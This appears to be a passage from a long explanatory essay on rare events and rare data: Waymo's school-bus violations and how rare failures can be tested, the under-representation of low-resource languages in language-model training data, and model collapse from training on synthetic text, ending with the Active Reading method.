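Waymo also says that its cars do better around school buses than human drivers, citing the 10,000 or more violations people commit each year in Austin. The counts alone don't support this. Waymo's cars had about two dozen violations there in roughly half a school year, or perhaps 48 over a full one. Their rate would be lower than the human rate only if they made up more than about 1 in 200 of the vehicles that meet a stopped bus. They might, but checking this requires a count of how often Waymo's cars and other vehicles meet stopped buses.

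Unlike fatal crashes, encounters with stopped school buses are common enough to measure how often Waymo's cars make a mistake. If the cars met 3,000 stopped buses a week, ten weeks without a violation would show with 95% confidence that they illegally pass fewer than 1 in 10,000. Waymo could repeat the test for each major release.

### A city without traffic lights

In December 2025 a major power failure in San Francisco put traffic lights out of action. Waymo's cars froze and blocked other vehicles, according to Lung and Carlson (2026), in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*

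A single dead traffic light is fairly common. A power cut across a city is much rarer, and it presents the same problem to a whole fleet at once, which breaks the 3/*n* rule's assumption that miles are independent. If a thousand cars each cross one junction with dead lights, each on a different day, they provide good evidence about such junctions, but almost none about what happens when all the cars need help in the same hour, or when one stopped car blocks the next. Engineers can test for this only by treating the whole fleet as the thing that might fail.

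### Searching the fleet's records

A fleet that records its driving can find unusual events much faster than one test car. Waymo has said that its fleet drives over four million miles a week. At that rate, the fleet would encounter a once-in-10-million-mile event every two or three weeks and a once-in-a-billion-mile event about every five years.

The school-bus fault shows that this can work on the road. Monitoring caught a car that had slowed to 5 miles an hour and then moved off too early, though this led to no crash or citation. But it took about eight weeks from that event to correct the fault in every car, and the cars received their 12 citations in the meantime. Searching also works best when someone knows what to look for, and a stop arm is easy to search for because the rule about it is clear.

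Engineers can also deliberately collect examples of a rare situation. Lung and Carlson report that Waymo met with Austin's school district in December 2025 to review data collection on different light patterns and conditions. Collecting this data addresses the uncertainty about signals more directly than the November correction did. It is hard to tell how much the examples improved the cars' driving. Further violations followed in January and March, though a lack of citations since then would be consistent with improvement. Examples collected in one city may also miss buses that look different elsewhere.

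### Simulated road scenarios

A simulator can repeat a rare event thousands of times without endangering anyone. To turn the results into a failure rate, engineers need to know how common each scenario is:

$$\text{failures per mile} = \sum_{\text{scenarios}} (\text{how often the scenario occurs per mile}) \times (\text{chance that the car fails in it})$$

If a scenario occurs once in 10 million miles and the car fails in one simulated run out of 1,000, that scenario adds one failure per 10 billion miles to the car's estimated failure rate. Waymo's fleet would need nearly 50 years to drive that far, but a computer can simulate several thousand runs quickly. However, the figure for how often the scenario occurs has to come from real driving data, and the estimate leaves out any scenario that nobody has thought of. As with the generated hurricanes, the result is also only as accurate as the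 simulator.

Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The first figure is less impressive than it looks, because many fatal crashes begin with someone speeding, drunk or distracted, and replacing that person removes the cause.

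Results on the road broadly agree with the simulation. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, where human drivers would have had about 404. The reduction was smaller for rear-end crashes, at 88 against 169, perhaps because a car can do little about a driver who hits it from behind. This is encouraging but indirect evidence, since the real crashes are not the simulated ones. Reconstructions of human crashes in Chandler also leave out mistakes that only software makes, such as stopping for a school bus and then calculating that the car is blocking it.

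Simulated comparisons can depend heavily on where they begin. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV near her school in Santa Monica. She had minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's statement that the car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before it hit her. Waymo also said that, in its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 miles an hour.

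The model compares braking once the child has appeared. It doesn't show whether a careful driver would have been driving at 17 miles an hour past a double-parked car, with other children and a crossing guard nearby. NHTSA's investigation covers how the cars are meant to behave near schools at such times.

### Asking a person, or staying off the road

Remote help lets a driverless car handle an event that its training did not cover. The software sends a question to a person elsewhere, who looks at the situation and replies. Waymo says an independent audit found its remote help programme in line with the industry's best practices.

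Referring a question to a person has the same appeal here as when a chatbot passes a hard question to an expert, and similar weaknesses. The software must detect that it needs help, and in the original school-bus fault it did not, because it had calculated that driving on was correct. The person must also answer correctly. On 12 January the software sent the right question but got a wrong answer, and the car would have obeyed the law if nobody had replied. Getting a second opinion before passing a possible school bus would take a few seconds and might catch such errors. It would also double the number of people needed, which could be a problem when a power cut causes every car to send questions at once.

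In November 2025, Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were picking up and dropping off children. Waymo refused. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what rule a company should use to decide when to stop operating after its cars have repeatedly broken the law, and notes that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in its cars. Granting the district's request would have prevented every kind of school-bus failure during those hours, including any that engineers had not yet discovered. It would also have left people without the taxis for part of each school day, and if Waymo's injury figures are right, some would have travelled in more dangerous cars instead.

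## Languages and traditions with few written records

A widely spoken language can still be rare in training data. About 80 million people speak Tagalog, yet it makes up only 0.010% of the pages in a 2026 edition of Common Crawl, the most important public source of training text. Icelandic has about 370,000 speakers but makes up 0.038%, or roughly 800 times as many pages per speaker. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) attributes the shortage of Tagalog to the dominance of English on the Philippine web.

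Everyone in a region may know a tradition, such as a wedding custom, that no web page describes. This is reporting bias on the scale of a whole culture. Badhe and colleagues describe a test in which models ranked American holidays accurately but did much worse on important events in Sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia.

### From web page to training text

Developers put web pages through several steps before training, and each step can shrink the share of a little-written language.

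The first step in preparing web pages as training data is to sort them by language. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) explains that if the software has no label for a language, it discards the page or files it under another language. Of the world's more than 7,000 languages, one widely used program recognises 176 and a newer one recognises 1,880.

The software also reports how confident it is, and older collections applied one cut-off, such as 70%, to every language. This discards more text in languages that the software finds hard to tell from their close relatives. When Penedo and colleagues trained small models on data selected with different cut-offs, Arabic and Russian did best above 80%, but Swahili did best at around 30%. (Even that removed almost 65% of the text labelled as Swahili.) They therefore set a separate cut-off for each language:

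$$\text{cut-off} = \max\{0.3,\ \min\{0.9,\ \text{median confidence} - \text{standard deviation}\}\}$$

A language with a median of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.25 gets a cut-off of 0.35. The resulting collection, FineWeb2, excludes English and covers more than 1,000 languages. But Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, found that African languages make up less than 0.5% of its documents.

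Next, filters remove pages that look like junk, often using rules written for English. One rule requires lines to end in punctuation, which informal Arabic often omits, so *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) waives it for Arabic. *Mangosteen* (2025), a collection of Thai text, raises the minimum document length from 50 words to 200 because most shorter Thai pages were poor text or came from gambling and pornography sites.

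There are no labelled examples of good and bad Somali to train a filter on. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) instead describes a filter that compares the five-character sequences in each document with those in 2,221 Somali Wikipedia articles and drops the 15% of documents with the least overlap. This is a sensible stopgap, but it makes encyclopedia writing the standard for good Somali, so the filter might discard a transcribed poem. It even discarded about 21% of the Wikipedia documents in the collection.

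A tokeniser splits text into tokens and gives common sequences of letters their own tokens, so one built mainly from English breaks words in other languages into many small pieces. The token premium is the number of tokens in a sentence divided by the number in its English equivalent. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) reports a premium for Bengali of 1.56 with GPT-4o's tokeniser and about 4.5 with those of two open model families, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. At a premium of 4.5, a model that can read 100 pages of English at once can read only about 22 pages of Bengali. A billion tokens of training data also hold less than a quarter as much text in Bengali as in English.

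*Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that premiums are high for small languages written in non-Latin scripts, but mostly not for those written in the Latin alphabet. Shan, spoken mainly in Myanmar, had a premium of 19 with the tokeniser of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Script only partly explains the difference, because Yoruba uses Latin letters and still had the highest premium of any language that *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* tested with GPT-4o's tokeniser.

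It is less clear how much a tokeniser harms accuracy. In *The Token Tax* (2025), which covers 16 African languages, each extra token per word was associated with a drop in accuracy of up to 18.5 percentage points, but the association was statistically significant in only about half the comparisons. Languages that tokenise badly also tend to have little training text, which could cause the same errors. Engineers can reduce the number of extra tokens these languages need. *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026) mentions a way of building a tokeniser that favours the languages it compresses worst.

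### How large the gap is, and whether it is closing

Burkert and colleagues, who work for the language-services company RWS TrainAI, tested 53 models between March and July 2026. Each model translated 50 difficult English sentences into 29 languages and back again. Three language models from different companies then judged how much of the original meaning had survived, on a scale from 0 to 1. These are average scores for six of the languages:

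| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of Common Crawl | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 215 | 2.53% | 0.89 |
| German | 135 | 5.98% | 0.88 |
| Maltese | 0.52 | 0.003% | 0.74 |
| Guarani | 6 | 0.001% | 0.31 |
| Quechua (Cusco-Collao) | under 1 | 0.001% | 0.30 |
| Fijian | 0.35 | 0.0001% | 0.29 |

Across all 29 languages, the correlation between the score and the logarithm of the language's share was 0.86. From German to Fijian, the score fell by about 0.12 for every tenfold drop in share.

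The gap between the best-supported and worst-supported languages is narrowing. Between models released in mid-2024 and mid-2026, the trend rose from 0.82 to 0.85 for the nine best-supported languages other than English and from 0.33 to 0.51 for the ten worst-supported, reducing the gap from 0.49 to 0.34. The worst-supported languages gained more partly because the best-supported had little room to improve. Few of the models date from before 2025. Still, the best recent models score about 0.74 on the worst-supported languages, and none of the early models came near that.

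Performance on poorly resourced languages depends heavily on the model. In a similar test, *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), Gemini-3-Flash scored 93.0 out of 100 on well-resourced languages and 79.4 on poorly resourced ones, where the next-best model scored 64.4. *MGAL* (2026), a test on long documents, found that large open models matched closed ones in well-resourced languages but fell behind in the others. This is a disadvantage for people who want a free model that works offline, and open models can also have much higher token premiums.

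Azime and colleagues report average scores over seven tasks in English and 14 African languages, for models that are now old. GPT-4.1 scored 81.0 in English and 67.0 in the African languages, and Gemma 3, a smaller open model, scored 79.5 and 52.6.

A widely spoken language can also contain poorly documented varieties. Badhe and colleagues cite work in which models often failed reasoning problems in African American Vernacular English that they solved in standard English. Models also did worse on messages in Indian languages when people typed them in Latin letters, as they often do on phones.

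### Facts with more than one account

Even when a subject is documented, a model may have learned only the best-documented version of it. *Blind Men and the Elephant*, published in August 2026, tests whether models recall accounts that differ. An account here is a value for one attribute of one subject, such as a person's date of birth. Two accounts differ if they can't both be true without qualification. Some sources give Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910, for example, and others give the 27th, the date of her baptism. Each account needs support from an authoritative source besides the page where researchers found it, but it can still be wrong.

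The researchers searched for disagreements among web pages that a standard quality filter had rejected, because they expected those pages to contain facts that rarely appear in models' training data. After checks by language models and people, 1,094 questions about 402 disagreements remained. The researchers tested 26 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and six proprietary ones on these questions. They instructed each model to give every value it remembered if it knew that sources disagreed.

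| Model | All accounts | Only some | None, or a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 (over a trillion parameters) | 52.38% | 45.25% | 2.38% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 50.37% | 47.44% | 2.19% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.18% | 47.17% | 2.65% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 32.27% | 59.23% | 8.50% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1.65% | 17.00% | 81.35% |

The three strongest models nearly always give one verified answer but leave out another almost half the time. Larger models recall at least part of the answer to far more questions, but much of this additional recall is incomplete. Thinking raised GPT-5.6-Sol's complete recall by 14 percentage points but slightly lowered that of the two smallest Qwen3.5 models. One of these two gave both 1817 and 1818 as Frederick Douglass's birth year without thinking, but only 1818 with thinking.

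The researchers also counted how many documents in a public collection supported each account. When the more common account had more documents, there were fewer complete failures but more one-sided answers. An increase of one standard deviation in documents supporting the less common account was associated with a 15-point rise in complete recall. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that adding text about a neglected account would help more than adding text about the subject in general.

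Giving more accounts is not always better. No model gave both reported totals for the votes in favour of a New Zealand marriage bill, 78 and 80, but the totals differ because the tally was corrected, and most people would want only the right number. The benchmark also provides little evidence about oral traditions. Many of its questions concern dates, prices and counts, and every account needs at least two written sources, so a story told in only one village could not have qualified.

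### Borrowing from other languages

A model can use some of what it learns in one language when it works in another. GPT-4.1 answered 59.9% of mathematics questions correctly in 14 African languages, compared with 82.4% in English. So little web text exists in these African languages that the model almost certainly learned most of its mathematics from text in other languages. This is good evidence that training on many languages together helps those with little text.

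Transfer should be strongest between related languages, because they share words and grammar. Azime and colleagues include Nigerian Pidgin among the languages they consider for safety tests partly because models transfer well to it, even though a standard translation collection omits it. Maltese may be another example. A straight line from German to Fijian would predict a score of about 0.47 for a language with Maltese's share of the web, but Maltese scores 0.74. Burkert and colleagues credit the carefully translated documents and steady investment that come with being an official language of the European Union. Transfer from Arabic, a related language, could also explain the score, and the test can't separate the two explanations.

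A model can transfer from one language to another only what works the same way in both, as with cyclones in different oceans. It can use arithmetic learned in English when working in Yoruba, but it cannot learn from English a Yoruba proverb that nobody has written down. A model can also carry English habits into languages where they don't belong. *Losing our Tail, Again* (Vanmassenhove, 2025) cites research in which models translating into Irish respelled English words to look Irish, something Irish speakers also do.

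Machine translation can produce as much training text as engineers want, but its quality is lowest in the languages that most need that text. Burkert and colleagues decided against measuring tokenisers on translated sentences because translations into the least-resourced languages were not yet good enough. Text too poor for counting tokens is unlikely to be good enough for training a model. Translated English text also describes mostly what English speakers write about, so a model trained on it learns the language but not the culture of its speakers.

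### Recording what nobody has written

If something is missing from the texts of both a language and its relatives, somebody has to record it. Speech is the obvious source for an oral tradition, but transcription software learns from recordings paired with transcripts, which are also scarce for these languages. People may have to transcribe the first recordings by hand and agree on how to spell the words.

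Recordings also yield little text. At 150 words a minute, 1,000 hours of talk comes to nine million words, while Penedo and colleagues note that recent language models typically train on trillions of tokens. Recordings therefore can't replace web text for teaching a model a language from scratch. They are much better suited to retrieval, because a system that can search the transcripts needs only one good account of a custom to answer a question about it.

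Working with a community helps to determine what is missing. Kamath and colleagues found that people describe more of what is in a photograph when someone asks them to. Similarly, a speaker asked about planting songs or kinship terms may supply what she would never have thought to post online. But this takes time and money, and a community may not want some of its knowledge in a public dataset.

### Do multilingual models wear languages down?

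Vanmassenhove argues that multilingual models reduce variety within languages as well as between them. A model that learns to predict text favours common words and constructions. People increasingly use models to write for them, and later models learn from the text that ends up on the web. In her earlier experiments, translation systems translated "president" as the masculine *président* far more often than the feminine *présidente*, and under repeated training the plural *présidentes* disappeared. She also points to a sudden rise in words such as "delve" and "crucial" in medical abstracts after companies released chatbots to the public.

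Translation scores for small languages are improving, which is some reason for optimism. Someone who can use a model in Kinyarwanda has one less reason to switch to English. But a model can make a language more useful while also making the people who write in it sound more alike, and translation scores measure only the first effect.

Measuring whether models flatten language requires comparing many texts by many writers over time. Vanmassenhove warns that the usual comparison of one model text with one human text can make the model look more varied than people are. She assumes that small languages will suffer most, which is plausible but unproven, since she does not measure it. She also accepts that others may see the flattening as useful standardisation.

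### Who can check an answer

In *Not All Perfect (Yet)*, an article for the United Nations University, Marwala recalls asking ChatGPT who Tshianeo Marwala was. It replied that she was his wife, but she is his grandmother. He thinks the model defaulted to the relationship that texts about public figures mention most. He could correct the mistake because she is family, but a stranger might have found nothing to check it against.

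Checking one language model's output with another is unreliable. Burkert and colleagues had linguists write sentences meant to fool models, then asked models whether each one contained an error. The best two were right about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and models missed errors more often than they raised false alarms. The models did far better on ordinary mistakes, so the result mainly concerns subtle points of grammar.

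A model's translation can be tested by having the model translate an English text into another language and back. The judge compares English with English, so they don't need to know the other language. But this test can miss errors. If a model respells an English word to look Irish, it can easily turn the invented word back into English, and the model isn't penalized for the error.

Speakers can catch such errors, but their judgments also need checking. Burkert and colleagues paid linguists only for sentences that fooled the models, which gave the linguists a reason to submit doubtful ones. Other linguists rejected about one in six. The test leaves out Kurdish because it has two competing standards and two writing systems, so educated speakers could disagree about what is correct.

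Traditions rarely have an agreed standard. Two elders may tell a story differently without either being wrong, and each can vouch only for her own version. If a collector records who told the story and where, a system can attribute the version it gives. Without such a record, a model's unchecked answer may end up online, where the next crawl could collect it as one of the few written sources on the subject.

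## Training on text the model wrote itself

New models learn partly from web text written by chatbots. Developers who run short of human text also generate synthetic data, which is training data produced by a model or simulator. Training a model on its own output can make it lose rare cases or help it learn them, depending largely on what input the model had when it generated the text.

### How a rare item disappears

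Suppose 1% of the birds in a wood are owls. A very simple model is trained on a sample of 100 birds and gives each species a probability equal to its share of the sample. The chance that the sample contains no owls is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, the model gives owls a probability of zero and never generates one. A second model trained on 100 birds generated by the first can't learn about owls either, and neither can any later model in the chain, unless someone adds new observations from the wood to the training data.

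If the first sample does contain an owl, the danger remains. The owls' share rises in some rounds and falls in others, and although it stays at 1% on average, it can never recover from zero. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how long this takes when each round uses only the previous model's output. Let λ be the number of times an item should appear in a sample, with samples of the same size in every round. For an item that makes up a small share of the sample, the chance that it has vanished by round *k* is about

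$$e^{-\lambda g_k} \qquad\text{where}\qquad g_1 = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad g_{k+1} = 1 - e^{-g_k}$$

The formula gives these chances of having lost the item:

| Expected appearances per sample | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 18% | 82% |
| 100 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 14% |

An item that appears ten times as many times takes about ten times as long to forget. The size of the sample matters only through its effect on the number of appearances, so a word that appears once in a trillion words is as likely to be forgotten as an owl that appears once in 100 birds. Suresh and colleagues conclude that forgetting is slow, which is true of fairly frequent words but much less reassuring for words that appear only once.

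Overall variety declines much more slowly than the rarest items disappear. Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, use a measure equivalent to the chance *D* that two items drawn at random are different. With *n* items per round, its average after *m* rounds is

$$D_m = D_0\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^m$$

With 100 birds per round, *D* falls by only about 10% in ten rounds, but the owls have an 84% chance of disappearing in that time. If the process continues for long enough, only one species remains. Each species' chance of being that one equals its original share, so the owls' chance is 1 in 100.

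### The early experiments

Researchers call this process model collapse, a term Ilia Shumailov and others introduced in 2023. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses rare cases, from late collapse, in which its output has little variety and barely resembles the original data. They identify limited samples as the main cause, but a model that is too simple for the data, or a training method that favours some patterns, can add further errors.

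They tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, using a collection of Wikipedia articles. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Training on the real articles reduced it from 115 to 34. Each later model trained on text generated by the previous one. The paper reports that perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points when the training data included no original text. The loss was minor when each round included a random 10% of the original text.

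The text itself deteriorated badly. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Penalising repetition didn't help and doubled perplexity compared with the original model.

This experiment shows that collapse can happen in a language model, but not how fast it happens in ordinary use. The models generated text by beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing words in proportion to their probability. That disfavours rare words in every round, even with an unlimited sample. But the prompts came from the real articles, so some human text influenced the output in every round.

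### Replacing, accumulating and refreshing the data

The owls disappear from the data because each round replaces all the earlier records. If the modeller instead keeps the original 100 records, which include one owl, each round adds 100 generated records to the pool. Even if the first generated batch has no owls, the pool of 200 still has one, so the next model gives owls a probability of 0.5%. They are rarer but can still reappear. Later batches also change the proportions less, because each is a smaller part of the pool.

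Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, set out the theory for data that follow a bell curve. If each round replaces the data, the spread of the curve shrinks to zero. If the data accumulate, the average variance (a measure of spread) settles at a fixed fraction of its original value:

$$\frac{\sin(\pi/\sqrt{n})}{\pi/\sqrt{n}}$$

With 100 examples per round, the figure is 98.4%. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) reports that many studies have found the error is limited in a similar way when developers add generated data to the original data.

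Unlike accumulation, fresh observations can supply a species that the first sample missed. If ten of the 100 records in each round come from the wood, the chance that they include an owl is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, so a lost species would return after about ten rounds on average.

Seddik and colleagues studied a third arrangement, in which every round includes the same real data. They proved that the model can drift only so far, however many rounds follow. Their formula guarantees that the drift stays small only if the amount of synthetic data grows no faster than the logarithm of the amount of real data. Developers who exceed that limit lose the guarantee, but their models won't necessarily collapse. In the researchers' simulations, variety stayed roughly constant as they added more synthetic data, although the probabilities drifted further from those of the first model.

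Seddik and colleagues found that training each model on the output of only the last few models delayed collapse but did not prevent it. When they sampled from all past rounds, including the real data, only one of 100 runs had collapsed to a single item after 500 rounds.

A process without any new real data can also remain stable if each round is sufficiently larger than the last. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, give the example of estimating an average from data with a variance of 1. If the real sample has *n* examples and round *t* generates *n_t*, the expected squared error after *T* estimates is

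$$\frac{1}{n} + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\frac{1}{n_t}$$

After *T* rounds with *n* examples in each, the error is *T*/*n*, which grows without limit. If the synthetic sample starts at 2*n* and doubles each round, the total error never exceeds 2/*n*. Larger samples reproduce the previous model more accurately, but they add no information about the world. They also require much more computation, since the tenth synthetic sample is about 1,000 times the size of the original. Xu and colleagues show that slower growth can also keep the error bounded if it is faster than linear, but that a biased training method needs faster growth than an unbiased one.

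Bias may explain why some experiments went worse than these results suggest. *A Tale of Tails* (2024) cites a report that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, collapsed after repeated training on its own pictures of faces, even when they were mixed with the original data and made up only 3% of the total. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) cites other researchers who argue that the danger has been exaggerated, because predictions of severe collapse depend on strong assumptions and collapse may be milder in realistic training.

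### When fresh data or filtering is not enough

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. For numerical reasons they stop slightly early, leaving a little noise in the result. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) studies what happens when each new model trains on a mixture of fresh real data and the previous model's output. It proves that even if training is otherwise perfect, the leftover noise accumulates until the models settle at a blurred version of the data.

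Fine detail suffers most, including the separate peaks that distinguish one kind of item from another. Suppose one round preserves a fraction *r* of some feature, and a fraction α of the training data is fresh. If *x* is the fraction that survives in the long run, then *x* must equal *r*(α + (1 − α)*x*), which gives

$$x = \frac{\alpha r}{1 - (1-\alpha)r}$$

With 10% fresh data, a coarse feature that is 99% preserved in each round ends at 91% of its original strength, while a fine feature that is 90% preserved ends at 47%. With 50% fresh data, they end at 98% and 82%. Khelifa and colleagues also prove that the compounding disappears if each new model leaves less noise than the last and the amount tends to zero. In practice, this would be hard to keep up indefinitely, because stopping early keeps the calculation stable.

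Developers often filter synthetic data to remove poor examples, but a filter can also remove rare ones. For example, a hospital that isn't allowed to combine its records with those of other hospitals might keep only the synthetic patients who resemble its own. Qiao and colleagues modelled such a filter as always keeping the examples closest to some preferred point, and proved that variety then shrinks to zero even if each new batch is added to the earlier data. The original records make up an ever smaller share of the total, and each filtered batch is less varied than the full output of the model that produced it.

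Their remedy is for several institutions to compute a shared reference without exchanging raw records, and to filter against it. This reduced the loss of variety in their experiments, but it can't protect a type of patient that none of the institutions has seen.

### Predicting the loss of a rare type

Running many rounds of training to find out whether a rare type will survive is expensive. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, tried to forecast the answer from models trained for a single round. They first trained many separate models on datasets containing different numbers of rare examples, and recorded how often each model generated the rare type. They combined these results with an exact formula for how many rare examples the next dataset would contain. The forecast for six rounds is

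$$\text{risk of loss} = \mu\,P_0\,P_1 \cdots P_5\,h$$

Here μ gives the chances of starting with each possible number of rare examples, each *P* gives the chances of moving from one number to another in a round, and *h* gives the chance of failure for each final number. Failure means that the most typical examples of the rare type have fallen below half their proper share.

This definition matters because a simple count can mislead. In one test on pictures of clothing, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags after six rounds, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their proper share. Images of other items had drifted across the classifier's boundary and were counted as bags, while real-looking bags had drifted away.

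In a test on simple two-dimensional data, the rare type made up 5% of the real data, and each dataset had 40 fresh examples and 88 generated ones. The researchers added random noise to the generated examples. With moderate noise on all of them, the forecast risk was 25.6% and the observed risk 26.4%. With stronger noise on a quarter of them, the figures were 50.2% and 52.4%. Both treatments added the same amount of noise on average, but the second had roughly double the risk, so the risk can't be predicted from the average alone.

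For nine of the ten kinds of generator tested, the average error was between 2.6 and 5.7 percentage points. For the tenth, a standard version of a diffusion method called DDIM, it was 16.4 points, because the model's behaviour kept changing from round to round. Zhang and colleagues could detect this drift only by running several rounds, and they also used some short multi-round runs to prepare the forecasts. The method therefore saves a lot of training but does not completely replace trials of the full process. The datasets had only 128 examples each and the tests did not include language models, so the method may not work for text.

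### Fluent text with missing words

A generator can lose rare words without training on its own output. *GRAFT* (Yang and Pan, 2026) studied ELF, a family of language models that apply diffusion to text. These models work on all the words of a passage at once, in numerical form, and convert the numbers into words only at the end. The table compares the largest ELF model's output with human text from the same source as the model's training data.

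| Frequency of the word in general use | Share of human text | Share of ELF text | ELF relative to human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–100 per million words | 21.27% | 22.64% | 1.06 |
| 1–10 per million | 8.12% | 5.82% | 0.72 |
| 0.1–1 per million | 2.51% | 0.80% | 0.32 |
| Under 0.1 per million | 0.86% | 0.26% | 0.30 |
| Not a word | 0.66% | 1.35% | 2.05 |

Increasing the model's size from 105 million to 652 million parameters did not bring back the rarest words. Standard quality measures also failed to show the problem. One uses GPT-2, an older language model, to measure how predictable the text is. As the smallest ELF model used more steps, this score improved from 44.5 to 19.0 (lower is better), even though repeated four-token phrases became 12 times as common. A general measure of vocabulary looked normal because common words dominate it.

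The model loses rare words when it averages the candidate words, before it settles on one, because the average of a rare word and a common one tends to be near the common one. It lost only 7% of rare words when the strongest competing word had very little probability, but 92% when that word had a lot. GPT-2 instead chooses a single word at each step, and it could produce rare words at anywhere from zero to 1.27 times the human rate, depending on the rule for choosing.

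Yang and Pan recovered rare words without further training. Partway through generation, their program picks out rare words that are reasonably probable but not on course to be chosen, fixes them in place and restarts. Across four models, this raised the frequency of rare words from 0.42–0.77 times the human rate to 0.82–1.10 times, but generation took 2.2 times as long on ELF. Matching the human rate doesn't show that the words fit the passage.

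They did not train new models on ELF's output, but the effect on the rarest words is easy to estimate. A word expected ten times in a collection of human text would be expected about three times in one written by ELF. The chance that it never appears would rise from about 0.005% to about 5%, before any further rounds of training.

### Turning one document into many lessons

So far, the models have mostly generated text or images from what they already contained. Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, gave the model a real document and had it write its own study material. The method has two stages:

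1. The model reads the document and suggests ways of studying it, such as putting events on a timeline, linking a fact to related ones, explaining it by analogy or setting a quiz.
2. The model applies each suggestion to the document separately. The results become training text.

For example, if the document describes a bridge that a little-known engineer built in 1874, one exercise might be to name the bridge's builder and another to name what the engineer built. A third might be to place the bridge on a timeline with others in the area. The fact then appears often, in different words and in both directions, which may help the model recall it as well as store it.

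Lin and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. They used two tests. SimpleWikiQA contains the 3,449 SimpleQA questions whose answers are in Wikipedia, and FinanceBench contains questions about companies' financial reports. They trained the model on the relevant documents, limiting each kind of generated material to about four billion words. The table gives the percentage of questions the model answered correctly without access to the documents, except in the last row.

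| Training material | SimpleWikiQA | FinanceBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 6.0 |
| The documents, repeated | 15.9 | 10.5 |
| Paraphrases | 25.7 | 17.6 |
| Questions and answers | 47.9 | 17.2 |
| Active Reading | 63.3 | 26.8 |
| Active Reading, aimed at the type of test | 66.3 | 25.2 |
| None, but with the document in the prompt | 65.9 | 44.4 |

Active Reading produced more varied material, and its results kept improving as the amount grew, while the benefit of paraphrases and questions levelled off. This variety probably explains its advantage, although Lin and colleagues did not test it separately from the other differences. Including more of the answers does not explain the advantage, since the question-and-answer material covered slightly more of them than Active Reading did.

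The 8-billion-parameter model scored higher after training on material it had written itself (66.3%) than after training on material written by a 70-billion-parameter model (62.3%). This is only one comparison, but it suggests that a model can learn from a document without training material from a stronger model.

The gains shrink when the model has more to learn. The documents for SimpleWikiQA are about 0.1% of Wikipedia, and adding 4 or 16 times as many other documents substantially lowered the scores. Lin and colleagues reversed the drop by letting each training step change the model more and by mixing in much more ordinary text. They then generated a trillion tokens from six million Wikipedia articles, about 170,000 tokens per article, and used them to train a model called WikiExpert.

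| Model | Parameters | SimpleQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 7.3 | 29.0 | 64.3 |
| WikiExpert | 8 billion | 23.5 | 31.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 17.1 | 41.5 | 82.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 24.9 | 40.0 | 82.9 |

WikiExpert gained most on SimpleQA, which concentrates on obscure facts, and nearly matched a model more than 80 times its size. But even if all its correct answers were in the SimpleWikiQA subset, it got only about 29% of that subset right, compared with 66% when the model studied just the relevant documents. Active Reading makes better use of a model's capacity, but that capacity still limits how much the model can learn.

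Looking up the document is still more accurate. A 70-billion-parameter model with the right document in its prompt scored 90.6% on SimpleWikiQA. Study material is more useful when a system can't search quickly or when a question requires it to combine many facts.

Developers have since adopted the method for specialist subjects. *EVE* (2026) describes a language model for Earth observation, the study of the planet by satellite and other instruments. The model's developers applied the chosen study strategies to sections of source documents. They also rewrote questions about particular documents so that the questions made sense without the documents.

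### What the model reads while it writes

Active Reading avoids the owl problem because the prompt for every exercise includes the source document, so the model can write about facts it could not have recalled. The document can already be in the training data. Llama had almost certainly seen these Wikipedia pages in training, but it could answer only 7% of the questions about them.

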